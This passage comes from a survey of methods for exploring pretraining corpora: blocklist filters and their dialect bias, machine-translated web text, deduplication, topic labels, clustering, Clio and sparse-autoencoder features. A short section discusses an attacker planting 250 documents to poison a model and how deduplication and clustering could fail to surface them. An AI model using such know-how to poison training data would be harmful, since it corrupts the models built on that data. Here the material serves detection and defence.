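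The filter removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed. This is expected when a filter discards any document containing a banned word, since longer documents have more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues used k-means to group a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by their distinctive words. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and infant care. Few people would have thought to search for infant care among documents removed for obscenity, so exploration succeeded here, although the finding is more about the filter than the corpus.

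Dodge and colleagues then tested whether the filter affected some groups of people more than others. Of 22 terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, those for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. They read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 36% of those with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

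A statistical model estimated the dialect of each document. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The estimates are rough because the model was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages, but the gap is too large to dismiss. African American English makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4, so a language model trained on C4 would probably serve speakers of that dialect worse.

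This is a harm to people, not only a matter of quality. However, the finding about dialects came from a targeted comparison of dialects that Dodge and colleagues chose in advance. Exploration had shown only that the filter discarded a lot of harmless text.

### How counting languages exposed mass translation

Dodge and colleagues found machine translation on one website. Three years later, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues counted how many languages each sentence appears in and found machine translation across the web (*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, 2024).

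Thompson and colleagues started from a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs in 90 languages. Its builders had used a multilingual model to compute an embedding for every sentence in 32 snapshots of Common Crawl, then paired sentences whose embeddings were close. Thompson and colleagues joined pairs that shared a sentence into larger groups. If "hello" pairs with Spanish "hola" and with Portuguese "olá", all three belong to one group. After they removed duplicates and near-duplicates, 6.4 billion sentences remained in 2.2 billion groups.

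Although 62.5% of groups had only two languages, 57% of the sentences were in groups with three or more. The 3.2% of groups with at least eight languages held 11.7% of all sentences. Sentences in languages with little text online tended to be in groups with more languages. Translated sentences in the ten smallest languages were in groups averaging 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest.

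A sentence in eight languages might come from a carefully translated international website, so the count alone didn't prove that machines had done the translating. Thompson and colleagues then had a program score the quality of random samples of up to a million translations for each of eight language combinations. Translations of sentences found in two languages averaged 74.5, and translations of those found in eight or more averaged 68.3. Scores dropped in all eight combinations and at every sentence length. Poor quality at this volume suggests machine translation, especially by the older systems that produced much of the text now online.

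The sentences also differed in length and topic. English sentences averaged 104 characters in groups of two and 60 in groups of eight or more. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences into 20 topics, and the share labeled "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% in groups of two to 40.1% in the largest groups. To find out why, Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of these sentences on the web.

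The vast majority came from articles that took little expertise or effort to write, on subjects such as tips for new boat owners or deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation. Thompson and colleagues concluded that people were probably producing such articles in English and translating them by machine into many languages to earn advertising money.

The evidence for machine translation is strong but indirect, since nobody observed how the pages were made. The method may also overestimate the amount. The model that matched the sentences tends to rate machine translations as closer to the original than human ones, by about three percentage points, so it may have missed some human translations. Common Crawl may also collect a disproportionate number of translated pages, because it follows links and web pages often link to their own translations. The crawls date from 2017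 to 2020, before chatbots made it easy to write such articles directly in any language.

Thompson and colleagues suspected this kind of content before they began, because they knew that machine translation had been cheap for decades and set out to study its effects. But they did not have to specify a phrase, a website or a topic, and they discovered the trade in low-quality articles only when they followed up the count. Reading documents one at a time would probably not have revealed it, because each English article looks like ordinary dull writing and becomes suspicious only when the same sentences turn up in many other languages.

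Much of the training text for a model in a small language may be machine translations of shallow articles. Thompson and colleagues warn that such models could produce less fluent text and more made-up facts. This is the largest problem these counts exposed, though like the others it is a defect of quality and only indirectly a danger.

### Repeated text in newer corpora

The corpora in these studies date from 2023 or earlier. Builders of newer ones routinely count duplicates, mainly to decide which documents to delete, and now look for near-duplicates as well. The usual method is MinHash, which measures the similarity of two documents as the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both. If two pages contain 100 distinct 5-grams in total and share 90 of them, their similarity is 0.9.

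Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program hashes all the 5-grams in each document and keeps only the smallest result. Any of the 100 5-grams is equally likely to have the smallest hash. If it is one of the 90 that the pages share, both pages keep the same number, which happens with probability 0.9. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus in many languages, does this with 14 groups of eight hash functions. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is

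1 − (1 − s^8)^14

That is almost 100% for a similarity of 0.9, 77% for 0.75 and only 5% for 0.5.

Even so, many near-duplicates remain in some of the best-known corpora, largely because their builders deduplicated them in parts. A program that processes one part at a time can't detect that a page also occurs in another part. If ten copies of a page are scattered at random over 100 parts, on average 9.6 survive. DCLM-baseline, which has 3.2 billion documents, was deduplicated in 100 parts. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the corpus, reports that a single MinHash pass over all of it would remove 85% of the documents.

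Part of that figure comes from the builders' original test for duplicates, which misses some that MinHash catches. But dividing the corpus clearly matters too. The same pass would have removed nothing from the published version of RefinedWeb, another web corpus, yet it would have removed 45% of a reconstruction that the DCLM team had deduplicated in 16 parts. FineWeb, a corpus of the same generation, has a similar problem. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) notes that FineWeb's builders deduplicated each snapshot of Common Crawl separately, which left a substantial number of duplicates.

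The same check showed that about 600 million of the 5.2 billion documents in the first version of Dolma were empty. A count of document lengths would have revealed this without anyone having to read the documents.

Duplication grows with the size of the corpus, since crawlers keep returning to the same pages. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of DCLM-baseline. Near-duplicates made up 33% of the documents in the smaller version and 83% in one built from 20 times as many crawl files. Exact copies also accumulate in archives that revisit a limited set of websites. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes 26 crawls of German academic websites that yielded 799 million texts, of which only 122 million were distinct.

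*Olmo 3* (2025) removed duplicates more thoroughly when building Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 language models. It filtered 104 snapshots of Common Crawl down to 38.7 billion documents, then removed duplicates in three stages. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. The last stage cut repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one copy of each, which removed another 14% of the text and left 9.7 billion documents. Some near-duplicates may have survived because the second stage searched each of 32 parts separately. *Olmo 3* then deliberately added repetition back, copying the pages that scored highest for quality up to seven times.

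Their reason was that repeated documents are often better than average. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from DCLM-baseline and averaged their scores on 22 tests. A random selection scored 44.4, and one made after removing all near-duplicates scored 41.7. The best of these simple selections used one copy of each document that had at least seven copies, and scored 45.8. A random selection also favours documents with many copies, because each copy is another chance to be picked, which probably explains why it beat the selection without near-duplicates. But too much repetition is harmful. A selection that kept whole groups of copies together scored 34.1.

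A very large number of copies is again a bad sign. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, treats very large groups of near-duplicates as spam or boilerplate and limits how often a model sees them. The number of copies alone doesn't show whether a text is a classic or junk, so someone has to look at the text. *Institutional Books* (2026), on a corpus of digitised books, compared 1.4 billion paragraphs, found that 73 million repeated another, and inspected 24 books that stood out. These were reprints, new editions and second copies of the same book.

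Removing duplicates also changes what an analyst can find afterwards. Suppose an attacker plants 250 identical documents in a corpus. If the builders deduplicate the whole corpus at once, one copy remains, which is much less likely to affect a model but very hard to find. If they deduplicate it in 100 separate parts, about 92 copies remain on average. An analyst could find these by counting duplicates across the whole corpus, but only if they opened that cluster among the millions of harmless ones. Neither deduplicating nor counting duplicates helps against an attacker who writes 250 different documents, because no two of them would share enough n-grams to count as copies.

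## What sorting documents by topic reveals and hides

Sorting a corpus by meaning could bring together harmful documents that share a subject but no wording. In one of the two main methods, people write a list of topic labels and a trained classifier assigns one to every document. In the other, an algorithm clusters the documents' embeddings and a language model then names each cluster. Clustering looks better suited to finding content nobody has thought of, because nobody has to name a category in advance, but an odd document can be as easy to miss in a cluster as under a label.

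### What clustering does with an odd document

Suppose an embedding is a single number instead of the usual several hundred. Three recipes are at 1, 2 and 3, three patents at 9, 10 and 11, and a ransom note at 16. An analyst runs k-means with two clusters, and the starting centres happen to be 1 and 2. The recipe at 1 is closer to the first centre, and everything else is closer to the second. The first centre stays at 1, while the second moves to 8.5, the average of the other six documents. The recipes at 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre, so they switch clusters. The centres move to 2 and 11.5, no more documents switch, and the algorithm stops.

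The ransom note ends up with the patents because k-means must assign every document to a cluster. A model that names the cluster from a sample would probably call it "patents". Asking for three clusters isolates the note only from some starting points. If the centres start at 2, 10 and 16, the note gets its own cluster, but if they start at 1, 2 and 9, the algorithm separates one recipe from the other two and leaves the note with the patents.

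Density-based algorithms form clusters in crowded regions and can leave other documents unassigned. Suppose the algorithm builds a cluster only around a document that has at least two others within a distance of 1.5. The recipe at 2 and the patent at 10 qualify, so each gets a cluster. The ransom note has no neighbours that close and stays unassigned. Douglas, Balci and Aylett–Bullock (2026), in *PRISM*, argue that forcing every text into a cluster can erase fine distinctions. The unassigned documents also provide a list of oddities to explore, though most oddities in web text are harmless.

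Leaving documents out can take a lot of computation. The algorithm in *PRISM* may have to compare every text with every other, which for C4 would mean about 67 quadrillion pairs. With 10,000 clusters, k-means compares each document only with the cluster centres, which takes about 3.6 trillion comparisons per round. This probably helps explain why people who cluster whole corpora tend to choose k-means.

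Both kinds of algorithm also depend on which texts the embeddings place close together. Douglas and colleagues had a large language model judge whether hard-to-distinguish pairs of film reviews said essentially the same thing. A standard embedding model rated a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one only 58% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. After training on 1,000 judged pairs, which cost about 20 cents to produce, it was right 91% of the time. A review that praises a film and one that condemns it share a subject, which may be why the model confused them before the extra training. A page that promotes a fraud and one that warns against it could end up in the same cluster for the same reason.

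### A map of the web in 24 topics and 24 formats

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, a set of fixed labels that several later projects adopted. Each web page gets one of 24 topics, such as Health or Religion, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Tutorial. A personal blog post about asthma would get the topic Health and the format Personal Blog.

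To write the lists, the researchers looked at existing web directories and the most common websites, then had Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, apply draft labels to sample pages. They reviewed the results and revised the labels. When the model could not reliably tell comment sections from discussion forums, for example, they merged the two. They also combined less common subjects so that every label would cover a reasonable share of the corpus. Mining, agriculture and manufacturing all come under Industrial. This keeps the map readable, but it also means that no rare kind of content has its own label.

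Running such a large model on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Wettig and colleagues trained two classifiers with 140 million parameters each to imitate it, one for topics and one for formats. They trained each classifier first on a million pages labeled by a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 labeled by the large one. The classifiers learn to reproduce the probabilities the large model assigns to all the labels, not just its top label.

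The topic classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of test pages and the format classifier on 91.8%. On the label with the lowest agreement, the figures were 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. But the tests included only pages where the large model's confidence in its answer was at least 75%. That excluded 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format, presumably including many of the strangest ones.

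The map covers 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, after basic cleaning and deduplication. The largest topic, Entertainment, makes up only 8.1%, followed by Politics at 7.9% and Finance & Business at 7.5%. Formats are less evenly distributed, with personal blogs at 22.9% and product pages at 11.5%. Adult content is the smallest topic at 1.1%, which is still more than 2 billion tokens. A ranking of websites would not have shown these totals, because the pages come from millions of sites.

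WebOrganizer's topic and format labels capture mostly different things. Wettig and colleagues checked this with normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label helps predict the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a corpus has two pages on cooking and two on law. If each subject has one blog post and one news article, knowing the topic doesn't help predict the format, and the score is 0. If both cooking pages are blog posts and both law pages are news articles, the score is 1. WebOrganizer's topics and formats score about 0.10.

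K-means clustering of the same corpus produced clusters that matched topic (a score of about 0.46) much better than format (0.13), and using 576 clusters instead of 24 made almost no difference. Someone relying on these clusters could easily miss a problem that mainly involves format, such as fake customer reviews spread over hundreds of subjects. The fixed labels do better here because people had already decided that format matters.

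### How quality filters change the mixture

Developers often score documents for quality and train only on the best. Wettig and colleagues used their labels to see what two popular filters select. The FineWeb-Edu filter estimates educational value, and the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The table gives the percentage of the corpus under selected labels.

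| Label | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Product Page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
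| Spam / Ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

FineWeb-Edu favors science and history, as expected. The DCLM filter nearly triples the share of creative writing and slightly raises the share of adult content. Labeling errors might explain the small rise in adult content, but the filter clearly doesn't remove such material, so developers can't rely on it to exclude pornography. This kind of hazard was already known, but the map revealed a side effect that developers couldn't have guessed from the filter's name.

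Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats alone. They trained models on documents chosen at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filter's own selection. This achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain across nine tests, but only 35% of DCLM's. Much of what FineWeb-Edu measures as quality is therefore a preference for certain topics and formats.

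### Which newer corpora have such labels

*Olmo 3* applied WebOrganizer's topics, but not its formats, to the deduplicated web documents that went into Dolma 3. Its developers first trained a simpler classifier to imitate Wettig and colleagues' model, which saved time. The developers then divided each topic into 20 levels of quality, producing 480 groups that averaged about 20 million documents, and used the groups to control how much of each kind of text to train on.

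Other projects have used the labels on existing corpora. *Olmix* (2026) divides the DCLM corpus into the 24 topics to study which proportions produce the best models. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses topics to balance a sample of Dolma, so that common subjects such as news don't crowd out the rest. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses the lists to compare Romanian web text with English.

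*DoTA-RAG* (2025) reports labels for 15 million documents from FineWeb. The largest topic is Finance & Business, at 9.1%. News articles make up 17.4% of the documents and personal blogs 15.6%. The labels were meant to help a question-answering system search only the relevant topics. All of these projects use labels to select, balance or find documents, and hazards are a minor concern in all of them.

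### What happens to a document that fits no label

WebOrganizer's instructions tell the large model to choose the best match from a list of topics and a list of formats, and neither list includes "other". The Spam / Ads format covers pages with no apparent purpose, but the topic list has no equivalent. The model might label a ransom note Crime & Law, and it must assign a topic even to a page of random characters.

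The model's probabilities could reveal a page that fits no label, since no label should get a high probability. But Wettig and colleagues' annotated corpus keeps only the most likely label for each page. A list of low-probability pages would also be very long. If the large model gave its top label a probability below 75% on 14% of C4, as it did on its test pages, the list would have 51 million documents, most of them probably ordinary pages that cover two topics. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the web to a few categories "can obscure important phenomena", and suggest letting pages have several labels.

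Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) made some progress toward this in *Essential-Web v1.0*. They labeled 23.6 billion web documents in 12 categories, including a subject code modeled on library catalogs, formats copied from WebOrganizer, the education level a reader needs, and errors in the text. A document can have a second label in each category, and the format lists include "Unclassified" for documents that are hard to classify.

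If only first labels are counted, the corpus contains 14.1 million different combinations, with an average of about 1,700 documents each. An analyst could list the rarest combinations and read those documents without looking for any particular content. Hojel and colleagues instead use the labels to select training data, but they also found that only 61.9% of the documents in another dataset, a collection of mathematical web pages called FineMath 3+, had mathematics as a first or second subject. Physics and economics were common among the others.

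Many rare combinations would be mistakes, because detailed labels are less reliable. Hojel and colleagues measured agreement between models with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two annotators agree on 90% of documents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The model that labeled their training examples scored 0.88 for the ten broadest subjects but 0.64 for the finest level, which has up to a thousand subjects.

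A labeler may also refuse to process harmful documents. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to describe documents by 18 properties, including safety, the presence of personal information and a one-sentence summary. They used commercial language models to produce training examples, but the content filters sometimes refused problematic documents, so they annotated a small number by hand. Refused documents would be a good place to look for hazards, although content filters mostly detect dangers that their makers foresaw.

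Scale is no longer much of an obstacle to labeling. Idahl and colleagues labeled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 processors, and have published labels for more than 3 billion documents from corpora such as FineWeb2 and Nemotron-CC. In their case studies, they found large differences in quality between corpora. In German, for example, 21.4% of documents in a corpus of PDF files were rated excellent, compared with 2.4% in FineWeb2. They checked the labels against another language model rather than people, so they may have missed errors that both models make. The one-sentence summaries are the most promising part for exploration because they don't force a document into a category, but Idahl and colleagues didn't evaluate them.

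### What Clio found in chat logs

The best evidence for clustering first and naming afterwards comes from Clio, the Anthropic system that clusters summaries of conversations and gives each cluster a title. The summarising model records what the user wants and may also record other properties of a conversation, such as the language. Clio also groups the clusters into broader ones, so analysts can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of specific clusters. They can also browse a map that places related clusters close together, and colour it by language or any other recorded property.

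Clio clusters summaries of conversations, so the question analysts ask the summarising model determines which conversations can be grouped together. Asking about a conversation's topic produces different clusters from asking about the user's prompting style. This lets analysts look at the same data in several ways, but anything the summary leaves out has no effect on the clusters.

Cluster titles become vaguer at higher levels of the hierarchy. In one public collection of chats, a user wants to reduce the memory that a language model takes up during training. The conversation is in a cluster on developing language models, which belongs to a broader cluster on machine learning. The top-level cluster is titled "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", and it also contains a question about what is "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". An analyst who read only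 the top-level titles would not learn that the collection included machine learning or philosophy.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, of which $45.00 is for the summaries, $3.75 for the titles and $0.06 for the broader groups.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects, with 18 topics, it assigned 84% correctly. They attribute the lower accuracy partly to the model's tendency to avoid writing or processing such text, and partly to overlap between the topics.

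These results are weaker evidence that Clio can discover topics than they seem. Clio formed the small clusters by itself, but Tamkin and colleagues then gave it the list of known topics and had it match each cluster to one. The topics were also common, averaging almost a thousand conversations each, so the test can't show whether Clio would find a topic with only five. When Clio also had to create the broad topics, most were sensible, such as a group for cheating at school and avoiding detection. But it put many geopolitics questions in a group that included troubleshooting technology.

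Clio's results on real conversations are more impressive. Anthropic found the spam network through a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt. A simple search for matching text would have missed some of the abuse that Clio exposed, because the wording varied.

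Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to find errors in their safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. For each cluster, they compared the share of conversations the classifiers flagged to the average concern score, from 1 to 5, that a language model assigned. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, one was probably wrong. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless material, including job applications and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

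This is a good use of exploration, since nobody had to guess in advance that translation was a weak point or that monsters would cause false alarms. But Clio found familiar kinds of abuse in unexpected forms, and the concern score depends on a model recognising something as harmful.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for rare but serious cases, such as "a single example of extreme misuse". It also can't prove that a kind of behaviour is absent. A summary may omit the important part, a cluster may be too mixed, or a cluster's title may be too broad. They therefore treat the clusters as leads and don't use the system to take automatic action against accounts.

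### What carries over to a pretraining corpus

Much of Clio's method should work on web pages. The average C4 document is shorter than the 1,000 tokens that Tamkin and colleagues assume for a conversation, and their comparison of classifiers with concern scores doesn't depend on the text being a chat. That comparison could show, for example, which subjects a corpus's toxicity filter handles badly.

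The number of clusters is a bigger problem than the cost of making them. The cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations. At that size, C4 would have about 3.6 million clusters, and reading their titles at five seconds each would take two and a half working years. An analyst would have to start from the broad headings and choose which to open, and would have no reason to open a vague or innocent one. Larger clusters would mean fewer titles, but a small group of harmful documents would be less likely to affect any of them.

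Long documents are also hard to summarize and classify. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, 96% were accurate, and the main error was omitting some requests from long conversations on several subjects. A book contains far more that a summary could omit. WebOrganizer's classifiers process at most 8,192 tokens, so they would process about 0.03% of the 28-million-token encyclopedia in The Pile. Splitting books into short passages would help but create many more items to cluster.

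Summaries of web pages may also reveal less about purpose than summaries of chatbot requests. Users usually have to tell a chatbot what they want, so a summary of the request comes close to stating its purpose. The purpose of a web page is rarely stated in its text, and spam written to influence a search engine, or text planted to influence a model, can look like an ordinary article about running shoes.

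Above all, web pages have no accounts. The keyword requests looked suspicious because so many accounts made the same one, and investigators could then examine everything those accounts had done. The closest equivalent in a corpus is the source domain, which can link pages on one website, but an attacker can spread text over many websites or post it on other people's. Some coordinated content might still stand out because it is so similar, as the mass-translated articles did when the same sentences appeared in many languages. Without accounts, though, it would be harder to tell a campaign from a popular subject.

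### What cluster maps of training text have shown

Clustering real pretraining corpora has produced less striking results. Yauney, Mimno and Reif clustered documents from The Pile in *Probing Heterogeneous Pretraining Datasets with Small Curated Datasets* and published samples from three of the clusters. One is clearly about books and writers. Another contains embroidery patterns, a complaint about graphics card software and a question about business listings on Google Maps. The third has Greek political news, a Polish police investigation and a report on an Argentine wind turbine factory, which seem to have little in common except that none is in English.

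Yauney and colleagues found the clusters hard to characterise, some more than others. They therefore compared them with benchmark datasets, whose contents people already know, by finding the closest cluster to each benchmark document. Many clusters of Common Crawl text were not the closest to any benchmark document. This revealed a gap in how developers evaluate models, but did not identify a hazard. The method is also least informative about clusters that resemble nothing familiar, which an explorer would most want to understand.

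Most other cluster maps are used to choose training data. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) divides documents into about 1,000 clusters, scores them with classifiers, discards the low-quality ones and merges similar ones. Wettig and colleagues mention a project that used 10,000 clusters to make the selected data more diverse. These procedures don't require a person to look inside a cluster, so a harmful group of documents in a high-scoring cluster would stay in the training data. These maps don't seem to have revealed any hazards, but hardly anyone was using them to look for one.

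Clusters can also form around boilerplate rather than subject matter. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) reports that the vast majority of k-means clusters in a collection of official documents centred on boilerplate, and that using more clusters exposed more templates. The clustering was meant to find boilerplate, and people inspected the results to remove false positives. But in a web corpus, templates could take up many of the clusters that an analyst hoped would reveal unusual subjects.

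Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, tried to identify the main arguments in Swiss news coverage of health care costs by clustering paragraphs with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. The attempt failed because the clusters formed around names and keywords, such as pharmaceutical companies and government ministries, rather than arguments. The paragraphs at the clusters' centres weren't distinctive, and BERTopic, a popular tool that lists keywords for each cluster, produced the same kind of groups.

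Flechtner solved the problem by giving up exploration. A language model used an expert report to write short descriptions of seven aspects of the debate and one of health costs in general, and the program ranked paragraphs by their similarity to each description. This worked better because the categories were known in advance, but Flechtner accepts that clustering may suit other purposes. A cluster around one company's name is useless for studying arguments about insurance but could be the first lead for someone checking a corpus for hidden advertising.

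## Testing whether a model can find unexpected content in training data

Topic labels and clusters can easily miss a threat in the last line of a recipe. A newer approach runs a language model on the document and uses the model's internal activity to list every concept anywhere in the text. For this recipe, the list should include both cooking and threats. Researchers have tested the approach by planting unusual text in a dataset.

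### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

When a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. Together they hold a lot of information about the text, but a single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so looking at the numbers one by one reveals little.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every number is zero. Its encoder computes the long list, a, from the activations, x. Its decoder then tries to reconstruct x from a. If the attempt is x̂, training minimises

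‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the numbers in a)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises long lists with many large entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest entries.

Suppose a model has only two activations and the long list has three entries, for dogs, law and French. The decoder turns one unit of dogs into (1, 0), one of law into (0, 1) and one of French into (0.6, 0.8). A token with activations (3, 4) could then be three units of dogs plus four of law, or five units of French. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but training favours French because its total is 5 rather than 7. That would be a mistake if the token came from a law about dogs. Such coincidences should be rarer with thousands of activations, but they show why a feature is only a hint about what a text contains.

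Each entry in the long list is a feature. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so analysts work out afterwards what each feature responds to. They usually show a language model phrases that activate the feature and phrases that don't, and ask what sets them apart. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from several autoencoders, including features for the dangers of bleach and ammonia, for people named Katie or Kathryn, and for speeches criticising Congress for doing nothing. A feature for the Byzantine Empire responds to "Eastern Roman Empire" and "Constantinople", and to French and Spanish texts on the subject. A feature like this could have helped the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, who searched for an "accident" when the documents described a "difficulty".

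Features are not especially good for finding content specified in advance. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier built on features did no better than one built on the original activations. This makes sense, because the autoencoder loses some information when it reconstructs the activations. In another evaluation of 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using features.

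Peng and colleagues argue that features are still valuable for discovery because an autoencoder supplies a list of concepts to look through, whereas someone has to name a concept before asking a model about it. However, they call a concept unknown if the researcher didn't know it was the answer to their question, so even a familiar concept like surprise would count if it turned out to predict which headlines people click on. It is harder to find a hazard that nobody had thought of.

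### How to compare texts without a query

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used features to explore collections of text. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and fed the model's activations into a 65,536-feature autoencoder from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. For each feature, they recorded the highest value on any token in the document. If cooking has the values 0, 6 and 2 on three tokens, threats 0, 0 and 5, and patents 0, 0 and 0, the document gets 6 for cooking, 5 for threats and 0 for patents. Converting these values to yes or no gives a list of two concepts, cooking and threats. Taking the maximum means that a concept that occurs only once still counts, whereas averaging over a long document would dilute it.

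An analyst can then count how many documents in each of two datasets contain each concept, and look at the largest differences. Jiang and colleagues tested this on film descriptions, where the genre was the known difference. The top five concepts matched the genre with an average score of 0.75 out of 1, while a language model asked directly for the main difference scored 0.90. On answers written in different tones, the scores were 0.80 and 0.78. Asking a language model therefore seems just as good for simple comparisons. Counting concepts costs less when there are many datasets to compare, because the reader model has to process each document only once. In their larger comparisons, the language model methods cost two to eight times as much.

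One of these comparisons exposed a fault that few people would have thought to search for. LLaVA-Next, which its developers made by further training a model called Vicuna-7B, gave answers with more stray remarks containing words such as "nobody" and "everybody" than Vicuna-7B did. One of these remarks was added to a refusal of a sexual request.

An analyst with only one corpus can look for concepts that occur together unusually often. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information. If P(i) is the share of documents that contain concept i, P(j) the share that contain concept j, and P(i,j) the share that contain both, the score is

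log[P(i,j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / −log P(i,j)

The fraction in square brackets is how often the concepts occur together divided by how often they would by chance. The score is 0 at the chance level and 1 if neither concept ever occurs without the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian and 50 contain emojis. By chance, one Croatian document in 20 would contain emojis. If all 10 do, the concepts occur together 20 times as often as expected, and the score is log 20 / log 100, or 0.65.

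Many high scores are trivial, since documents about dogs also tend to be about pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings. There are still many pairs to check, because the 61,521 labeled features form about 1.9 billion pairs in total. Rare concepts can also score highly by accident. For example, two concepts that each occur in only one document score 1 if they occur in the same one.

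### Planting odd texts among ordinary ones

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues added 10 machine-written texts to 990 documents from The Pile. The planted texts had unusual combinations of properties: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The last combination created two pairings, economics with academic style and economics with conservative views. Concepts matching all the planted pairings appeared among the pairs with high scores and dissimilar labels.

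For comparison, they gave the same 1,000 documents to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations, even small ones, between meaningfully different features. They did this ten times, shuffling the documents each time. The model found the planted pairings in some runs and missed them in others, even with output randomness at its lowest setting.

They then repeated the test with 10,000 texts, between 0.1% and 1% of them planted. The features again revealed the pairings, and the share of relevant pairs on the list rose as they planted more texts. The language model couldn't process all the texts at once, so they gave it ten batches of 1,000. The table shows in how many batches it identified each pairing.

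| Planted pairing | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model was clearly erratic, but the comparison is slightly unfair. With 20 planted texts, each batch held two on average, while the feature counts covered all 10,000 texts. When there were 50 or more planted texts, someone who read the model's reports on all ten batches would have seen every pairing at least once.

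The test also provides only limited evidence about discovery. Jiang and colleagues used keywords to decide which pairs on the list were relevant, so a pair counted for the Croatian texts if one label contained a word such as "croatian" or "slavic" and the other contained "emoji" or "emoticon". An analyst who hadn't planted the texts would have had to pick those pairs out from all the others. The planted texts were also fairly common. Even at 0.1%, they were about 1,460 times as common as the 250 harmful documents in the earlier C4 examples. Finally, each planted text combined two concepts that seldom go together, which harmful text doesn't have to do. For example, an ordinary chemistry lesson with one dangerous step might contain only concepts that often occur together.

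### What the pairings revealed in real data

In 5,000 documents from The Pile, the method found that question-and-answer text tends to occur with software, and biographies with lists of categories. The documents behind these patterns came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and Wikipedia. Both are major sources of The Pile, so a count of sources would have shown the same thing. In 5,000 internet comments, the method found that offensive language tends to occur with mentions of race, gender and religion, which is a real problem but not a surprising one.

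The best discovery came from the data used to teach the model Tulu 3 to follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses and looked for concepts in the prompts that tended to appear with particular concepts in the responses. Prompts with mathematics, lists and mathematical notation tended to have responses that expressed hope. The researchers then read the documents and found that many answers to mathematics problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison had not found this.

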